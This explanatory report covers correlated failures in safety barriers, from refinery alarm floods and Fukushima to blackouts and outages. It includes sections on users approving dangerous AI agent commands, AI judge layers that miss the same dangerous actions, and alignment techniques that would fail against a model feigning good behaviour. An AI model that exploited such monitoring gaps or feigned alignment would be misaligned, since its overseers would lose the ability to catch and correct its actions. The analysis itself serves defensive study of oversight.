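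A large team's advantage depends on requests arriving independently. If one event makes everybody ask at the same moment, a large team is no better protected than a small one. When requests arrive at twice the rate it can handle, a team of any size falls behind by an hour's work every hour.

A slow answer is dangerous if the process carries on in the meantime, because a late answer is then as bad as none. If the process stops and waits, the delay only wastes time and money. Reviewers can also keep the queue short by checking each request less carefully, so short waiting times don't show that the reviews are thorough.

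### Alarm floods

In a control room, one fault can set off many alarms, each requiring a response from the operator. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as a period in which alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

HSE's report on the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, describes one of the best-known cases. On the morning of 24 July, an electrical storm caused a fire and a series of disturbances at the plant. Operators kept one unit running. A valve there was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbon built up in a vessel and flowed into the relief system, where it overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid on its way to the flare. The drum's outlet pipe broke. About five hours after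 the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most alarms were set to high priority, which made the urgent ones hard to pick out, and the displays gave no overview of the process. The operators had hours to discover the closed valve, so a lack of time alone does not explain why they didn't find it.

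Industry guidance sets far lower limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* summarises a guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Milford Haven operators received about 25 times the upset limit. The same page quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators faced at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, and where investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

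How fast alarms arrive may matter more than what share of them are irrelevant. In an experiment that Stanton et al. describe in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, people had to spot target alarms among others. Their performance depended on whether alarms came every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, but not on whether targets made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the total. Stanton et al. add that plant operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms in real time, though the alarm rate at Milford Haven was within the range they tested. They recommend defining and presenting alarms better over blocking them once triggered.

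Alarm floods also undermine the common assumption in safety calculations that an operator's failure rate is the same in all conditions. Beedle's figure of one failure in ten may be fair for a single alarm on a quiet day, but much too low if the vessel overfills during a plant-wide upset and the operator has dozens of other alarms to deal with. An average alarm rate can hide this problem, because a plant can meet the limit of one alarm every ten minutes over a month even if most of its alarms arrive within a few hours.

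### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent that has to ask before acting relies on its user to review its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests.

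That doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem willing to object when they read something properly. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two figures are hard to compare.

The company got more direct evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The human check was weak from the start and weakened further with use, even though no requests were queued.

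A valve that has just worked 50 times is more likely than average to work the next time, because any fault would probably have shown up already. But these reviewers seem less likely than average to catch a harmful request after 50 harmless ones, because they may have come to expect requests to be harmless.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, which it published to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

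Users' behavior in real work supports the same conclusion, though. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either used a mode that skips the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. People may therefore remove a barrier that protects them if it interrupts them too often.

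### "Going solid"

Lack of slack can affect a whole organisation as well as a single reviewer. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how this happens in hospitals. Most healthcare used to be loosely coupled, so a hospital could absorb a short surge of patients. Modern management and information systems made hospitals more efficient, but in doing so removed the buffers that had absorbed the surges.

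The term "going solid" comes from nuclear engineering. The cooling circuit of a pressurised water reactor normally has a cushion of steam in one vessel, and the steam compresses when the water expands. If water fills the vessel, the circuit has "gone solid", and a small change in volume produces a large jump in pressure. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to avoid this when they cut back the emergency water.

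A spare hospital bed can be the same sort of cushion. Suppose a patient is ready to leave intensive care, but the bed on the ordinary ward won't be ready for two hours. Hardly anyone notices the delay if intensive care has a free bed, but if it is full, a patient who has just had surgery has to stay in the operating theatre, and the next emergency operation can't start. A room cleaned late on another floor can then delay an operation. *Going solid* describes such a hospital as dependent on "seemingly insignificant events in seemingly distant areas".

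Leveson and colleagues treat coupling as a property of a design. Cook and Rasmussen add that a hospital can change from loosely to tightly coupled in an afternoon, with no change to its design. A good safety record from a time when beds were free is therefore weak evidence of how safe the hospital is when it is full. Cook and Rasmussen's model describes how safety changes, but it cannot be used to estimate how many patients full hospitals harm. Keeping beds free also costs money every day, and the spare beds may be needed on only a few days a year, so managers who judge them by an ordinary week will see waste.

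### The San Francisco blackout

A sudden outage in San Francisco affected everyone at once, and human capacity was limited. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city and described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), which was reviewing its permit rules for such fleets.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area.

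Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Some lights had gone out by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble. Around 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back, but only because its own facilities had lost power.

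At around 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

Over the 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition, which covers stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help. Dark signals did not cause all of them. Waymo says the total may include stops due to erratic drivers, heavy traffic and ordinary road conditions, and that it can't always tell whether a car really needed the help it received. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency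 workers moved a car. The count is probably too high as a measure of delays at dark signals, but it leaves out every wait shorter than two minutes.

The cars were mostly able to handle the junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post about the outage, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The weak point was the extra check required by Waymo's confirmation rules. Waymo writes that it introduced these rules "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now changing them to suit its current scale. The rules had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo had not replaced them after those outages or after more than 100 million driverless miles.

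A rule that is cautious for a few cars can become hazardous when several hundred follow it. One car waiting at a junction does little harm, but many waiting at once can block streets that fire engines need. Any sailor is allowed to abort a carrier landing because aborting is nearly always safe, whereas in San Francisco stopping became less safe as more cars did it.

The sudden change after five quiet hours is consistent with a queue reaching its limit. This is only a plausible explanation, because Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include the number of requests or of assistants on duty. Waymo also doesn't explain in them why the surge came so late. The sun set just before 5 PM, which may have lowered the cars' confidence, or the congestion may have kept more of them in the area.

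Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in such requests, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. Reducing requests avoids the queue without hiring more assistants, but it may also remove some protection, depending on how often assistants stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing. The share of requests that assistants turned down would help show how much protection was lost, but neither account of the outage includes it.

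## Why do several barriers fail together?

Operators can put another barrier behind one that may be worn or overloaded. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Each barrier can stop the hazard alone, so people stay safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

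The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. A hazard gets through only when holes in every slice line up. This seldom happens if the holes fall at random, but a single shared cause can make a hole in the same place in every slice.

### The multiplication argument

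Suppose two barriers each fail in 1 percent of demands. If they are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or one in 10,000. Beedle's calculation for the vessel relied on the same step. The argument is attractive because several mediocre barriers seem to add up to an excellent one, and because engineers can test each barrier alone. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case nine of the ten add nothing.

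Most real barriers lie somewhere in between. Engineers often describe how far with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a barrier's failures that have a common cause. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes. With β = 0.1, a barrier that fails in 1 percent of demands fails from the common cause in 0.1 percent and for reasons of its own in 0.9 percent. Two such barriers both fail in

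0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

of demands, about eleven times the rate that multiplication predicts. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which stays the same however many barriers share the cause.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

Adding a third barrier makes joint failure only about 7 percent rarer. If the barriers failed independently, it would make joint failure a hundred times rarer. Lowering β to 0.01, for example by moving one of the two original barriers to another building, would cut the joint failure rate to about 0.0002.

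The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every barrier, although a real one may spare some. It is also partly an estimate of what analysts don't know. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses common-cause failures in plant models to represent significant dependencies whose mechanisms the models don't show explicitly. An analyst who knows that an alarm takes its signal from a faulty controller can add that link to the model. The beta factor accounts for dependencies left out of the model, such as a technician's miscalibration of two sensors in the same way.

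Growth may well raise β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. Companies tend to standardise as they expand, so they end up with hundreds of valves of one design that the same crew maintains from the same manual. Each valve may be as reliable as before, or more so, but a mistake in the design, the manual or the crew's work can make many of them fail together.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. Three of its six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. The plant's emergency diesel generators started up to power the cooling pumps.

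About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant. Engineers had designed its defences for waves of about 6 metres, and the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power and some of the backup batteries. Over the next few days, the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The plant had more than a dozen emergency generators, and after the flood only one could still supply power. If each generator failed 1 percent of the times it was needed, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve at once would be one in 10²⁴. The real chance was at least as high as the chance of a wave that size, and adding more generators in the same basements would not have lowered it.

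Some of the generators were cooled by air, and the rest by seawater. Two of the air-cooled generators, near reactors 2 and 4, survived the flood, but the switchgear they depended on was flooded, so the different design did not help. The one generator that kept working, at reactor 6, was also air-cooled. Operators connected it to reactor 5 as well, which helped them bring both reactors safely to a cold shutdown.

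That link between neighbouring reactors was useful, but others did harm. A hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid to help reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, whose core held no fuel at the time, and exploded there. Debris and radiation then slowed work across the site. One failure set off another, on top of the common cause that began the accident, and a risk calculation that treats each reactor alone leaves out both the common cause and the spread of failures between reactors.

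The nuclear industry's first guideline on modelling failures that share a cause dates from 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. But a model can include a flood only at the height and frequency someone has assumed.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers can look for physical links between barriers, such as a shared basement. But barriers can also fail together without any physical link, and the best evidence for this comes from software.

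A spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. In *N-version programming*, separate teams instead write their own programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Proponents hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results on a test differed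 from those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so they were not confined to classmates.

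About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. The cosine error made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

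The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson reply that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others made. They limit their conclusion to this one application and claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts.

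### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such a result was likely. They imagine a large population of programmers who work entirely apart. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of those programmers whose program would fail on it. For any one input, two programs picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, this gives

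chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the familiar multiplication. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely.

To see how large the second term can be, suppose that every program handles the same 98 percent of inputs correctly, while half of all programs fail on any given input in the other 2 percent. Each program then fails 1 percent of the time on average. Two fail together in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of cases, or one in 200, which is fifty times the one in 10,000 that multiplying their failure rates would give. This can happen even if the programmers share no code and had different teachers. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. A third program would reduce joint failures more here than under the beta factor, but only by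 half.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much more reliable a majority vote among five programs would be than a single program, using a hypothetical spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable. The vote failed about 100 times less often, but it would have failed more than 100,000 times less often if the programs had failed independently. They also point out that on inputs most programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A stack of safety barriers doesn't have this problem, since it fails only if every barrier does.

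AI systems show the same pattern when they write the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 task to AI coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 predicted. Many of the failures came from one mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

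Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

In theory, teams that use different methods could do better. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which two teams must work in different ways, so each has its own pattern of difficulty. If inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, joint failures are even rarer than they would be if the teams' failures were independent.

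In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) worries that when AI models both write and check software, the checker may miss the writer's flaws because both models learned them as normal from overlapping collections of public code. If this is right, buying the checker from a different company removes only part of the problem, because the companies' training data still overlap. Ghanem presents the full claim, which covers building, defending and testing software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured.

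### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai compare seven of them against seven *failure modes*, which are conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. They argue case by case whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition, producing a grid of 49 judgements.

Three of the techniques take few resources to apply to current models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable model to supervise the training of a more capable one. Dung and Mai judge the AI-rated variant and weak-to-strong generalisation vulnerable to the same six conditions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback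 vulnerable to five of them. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer were nearly as hard as producing it. Using all three together might therefore add much less protection than their number suggests.

Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, while representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity. The two techniques mostly fail under different conditions. The only condition on the grid that defeats both is that a model may draw dangerous lessons from its safety training that show up in new situations. Every technique except Scientist AI has this weakness. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable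 than ordinary models, so companies would have little reason to rely on it.

That reluctance to accept the burden of a safety technique is one of the seven conditions, but it differs from the others because combining techniques doesn't offset it. A technique that detects deception can make up for another that doesn't, but a technique that is easy to adopt doesn't make a burdensome one easier to adopt. Developers may therefore not build the safest combinations.

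Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They didn't measure any failures, and their grid doesn't show how likely each condition is or how often a vulnerable technique would fail in it. Two techniques can also share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, as the programs with the cosine error mostly did. In places the grid contradicts the text. The grid lists iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among AIs, as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that those AIs may be prone to both. This weakens the case for the technique, which Dung and Mai recommend partly because it has so few failure modes. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail in different conditions from any of the seven techniques in the grid. The grid is most useful as a list of combinations to test.

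### Rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among barriers that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One barrier, a rule layer, compares the text of a proposed action with 174 fixed patterns. The others, AI judges, are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

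The rule layer missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, 1.4 percent of the actions would have gotten past both, and 1.3 percent did, or 7 of 560. For two judges that each missed 10.5 percent, the same calculation gives 1.1 percent, but 5.2 percent got past both, or 29 actions, nearly five times as many as expected.

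Yang converts such results into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10 percent count as two if together they miss 1 percent, as one and a half if they miss 3.2 percent, and as one if they still miss 10 percent. Two AI judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on whether passing an action to a human was treated as catching it. The rule layer plus one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

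Judges from different companies also overlapped. Three of the four main judges came from a single company, but when Yang added a judge from a third company, each of its pairings with the others still amounted to only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. This fits Ghanem's suspicion that changing vendors does little.

Shared training is not necessarily why the judges fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation may be enough, since some actions could be hard for any language model to judge. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong, then estimated how much of the judges' excess joint failure difficulty accounted for. The estimate ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on which layers set the score and what counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data are not enough to determine the share, and that the remainder is not evidence of a common flaw in the judges.

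The rule layer also had only seven joint misses, and a formal test did not establish independence, so Yang can say only that no overlap was detectable. Nobody in the study was adapting their actions to get past the barriers, so the figures don't describe a determined attacker.

The rule layer did much worse on unfamiliar material, which matters more to anyone who wants to rely on such a result elsewhere. It missed about 6 percent on two of the three collections of actions, but its developers had tuned the rules on one of these and patched them in response to the other. On the third collection, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services, it missed 53 percent. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses.

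The independence may not transfer either. Yang also tested the barriers on risky commands that another research team collected. Every layer missed most of them, and the overlap between the rule layer's misses and each judge's was about midway between independence and complete overlap. A developer who measured the stack only on the original actions would have overestimated both how much the rule layer catches and how independent its failures are from the judges' failures.

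### What diversity buys and what it costs

Diverse barriers are usually more reliable than a single one, even when they are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were worse than some single programs. An average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular combination is safe, so engineers have to measure the combination they intend to use. Because joint failures are rare, this takes far more tests than checking each barrier alone.

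A barrier's own accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much it will add to other barriers. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent on the stricter count, which treats passing an action to a human as a miss. But every group of three judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently to one that fails less. However, a different technique can still miss too many actions to add much. A simple list of 50 banned patterns worked differently from the judges, but it missed 86 percent of dangerous actions and added very little to what the judges caught.

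The most obvious drawback of diversity is its cost, since each additional program or barrier must be developed and maintained. Diversity also makes a system more complicated, which was Perrow's objection to redundancy. It can also weaken other protections. Airbus used separately written software in the flight controls of its A320 family. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit.

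When any one barrier can stop an action, independence between barriers makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. Suppose two barriers each wrongly block 3 percent of harmless actions. Together they block 3 percent if they make the same errors, but nearly 6 percent if their errors are independent. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent had already turned off a check that interrupted them too often.

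## How does a local failure spread through a coupled system?

A flood or a shared design mistake can disable several barriers at once. In a cascade, parts fail one after another because each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work.

### The simplest model

Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then causes m more, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

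1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This comes to 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. If m is above 1, a cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until few parts are left to fail. Mathematicians call this model a branching process and also use it for epidemics, where m is the average number of people each patient infects.

Cascades vary in size, and the average total doesn't show how much. The table below assumes that the system has many thousands of parts and that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events.

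| m | Average total failures | Cascades that stop after one or two failures | Cascades of 1,000 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% | about 1 in 60 |

When m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade size grows tenfold, but cascades of at least 1,000 failures become more than a thousand times as common. The typical cascade hardly changes, so an operator who watches everyday incidents would notice very little. At m = 0.99, only one cascade in 60 reaches 1,000 failures, but these cascades account for about three-quarters of all failures. A record of 30 incidents would probably contain none of them, and its average would then be far too low.

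### Why heavier load makes failures spread

In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) use a model of 1,000 identical parts to show how m depends on load. Each part fails when its load exceeds 1. The starting loads are spread evenly between a minimum and 1. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other part, so any part that was within 0.0004 of its limit also fails.

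If the average load is 0.6, the loads range from 0.2 to 1, and m, the average number of parts within 0.0004 of the limit, is 1,000 × 0.0004 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. At an average load of 0.8, the loads range only from 0.6 to 1, so twice as many parts are that close to the limit and m is 1. At 0.9, m is 2. Raising the average load by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, therefore quadruples m.

At a loading of 0.6, a small disturbance to the system almost never leads to a large cascade. At 0.9, it brings down all 1,000 parts 80 percent of the time. The average number of failures starts to rise sharply at 0.8, which Dobson and colleagues call the critical loading.

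Power grids behave similarly, though the details are much messier. When a transmission line carries too much power, automatic protection disconnects it before it is damaged. The power shifts at once to other lines, some of them far away, so this barrier protects one line by adding load to others. If the whole grid is heavily loaded, more power has to shift, the other lines have less room for it, and operators have fewer options.

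### Do power grids run close to the critical point?

More realistic simulations also have a critical loading. Researchers at the University of Manchester simulated a detailed model of a European grid and found that average blackout size rose sharply once load passed a certain level. Dobson and colleagues describe another simulation in which the rise was more gradual, so the sharpness of the change may depend on the model.

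Records of real blackouts have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large ones are much more common than they would be if failures were independent. In some of the North American data, a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If costs grow in proportion to size, the few huge blackouts cost about as much in total as the many small ones. Dobson and colleagues report similar patterns in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. A branching process at m = 1 also produces a heavy tail, so these records are consistent with grids running near their critical point.

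Outage costs can have a tail so heavy that the average is nearly useless. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) examines outages in the local networks of five American utilities. At one of them, an outage ten times as costly was only about 5.6 times as rare. If that pattern continued without limit, the average cost would be infinite. A utility's limited number of customers keeps the average finite, but in practice it depends on whether the record happens to include a disaster.

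Dobson and colleagues argue that economic pressure pushes grids towards the critical point. Demand on a grid grows by about 2 percent a year. When blackouts are rare, spare capacity looks wasteful, and companies use it to save money. Once load passes the critical point, large blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the grid, which lowers the load relative to capacity. When the researchers added slow demand growth and upgrades to their simulation, the simulated grid settled near the critical point by itself. In this model, some measures that prevented small blackouts eventually made large ones more frequent.

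The argument about incentives is plausible, and hospitals that fill their spare beds face similar pressure. But the blackout record doesn't prove it, because other processes can produce the same heavy tail. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) describes a rival explanation in which blackout sizes reflect how unevenly demand is distributed. A few places use far more power than the rest, so blackouts that cut them off are far larger. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) reaches a result consistent with this in a more general model. If this explanation is right, a heavy tail is not a sign that the grid is overloaded or near a critical point.

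### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through excessive voltage rather than overloaded lines. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its summary of the panel's final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe.

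Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up. To hold it down, generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Spain's grid was absorbing too little reactive power when the need was greatest.

Voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Power later started to swing back and forth across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators damped the swings with an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the normal range. Voltage had at times been too low during the swings, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. They had to reconnect these by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

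Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped quickly, their absorption dropped with it. Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty.

At 12:32:57, a transformer disconnected in the province of Granada, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind the transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Nineteen seconds later, plants in Badajoz generating 727 megawatts disconnected, and a second after that, plants in five provinces generating another 928 megawatts followed. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. At 12:33:19, the peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco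 had disconnected.

The three early losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of Spain's load. Spain then lost its entire load, which was 25,638 megawatts according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

The generators' own protection helped spread the collapse. Each plant that disconnected saved its equipment from high voltage but stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.

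Another barrier, automatic load shedding, worked as designed but was meant for power shortages. It cuts off some customers to bring demand back in line with supply. It activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Some protective actions helped. The reactors that operators connected steadied the voltage until 12:32. The loss of the lines to France probably helped contain the blackout, since the rest of Europe was unaffected except for a brief outage in a small area of southern France.

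This case complicates the idea that m rises with load. The lines had plenty of spare capacity, and in some places their light load was part of the problem. The barriers that controlled voltage had too little capacity left. An engineer who checked only how close the lines were to overload would have missed the danger.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that operates Spain's transmission grid, blamed generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. It said its own reactors had operated correctly but could not replace that control. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The ENTSO-E panel agrees that generators contributed, but it also lists the slow manual switching of reactors as a cause and names no single root cause. The blackout was the first of its kind, but EPRI, an American power research institute, notes that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its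 voltage limits before the blackout and that generators had often disconnected as a result.

### When retries keep an outage going

Computer systems can remain overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such cases. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock starts a feedback loop that keeps the system failing after the shock ends.

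Retries often sustain the loop. A program that gets no answer usually sends its request again, which is sensible if the first request was lost. But if the server is slow, the second request gives it more work.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A program that gets no answer resends its request every four steps. After a brief surge in demand, the server catches up. After a longer surge, the wait exceeds four steps, so every request arrives at least twice. The server then receives 60 or more requests per step and can never catch up, because it spends much of its time answering repeats of requests it has already answered. Its backlog keeps growing after demand returns to normal, whereas a human reviewer's backlog shrinks once people send fewer requests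 than the reviewer can handle.

Each program's behavior is reasonable on its own, but the combination causes the failure, so testing either one alone would not reveal it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the problem disappears if programs wait longer and longer between attempts, or if the server answers new requests before repeated ones. They prefer the second remedy because it avoids the extra waiting.

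Huang (2022) surveyed more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. Metastable failures therefore seem to be a small share of reported incidents, although companies publicly report only some of their outages, and many reports may omit the details needed to recognise the pattern. Although retries can sustain these failures, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) counts them among the standard ways to make software resilient. Instead of abandoning such tools, the paper proposes ways to predict when a service will be vulnerable.

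### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began at its Virginia data centres at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025.

Many other AWS services depend on the database DynamoDB, and they find it by looking up its address in a directory. Three copies of a program kept this directory up to date, working independently so that updates could continue if one failed. This redundancy created the conditions for that night's fault, much as Perrow warned. One copy was unusually slow and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

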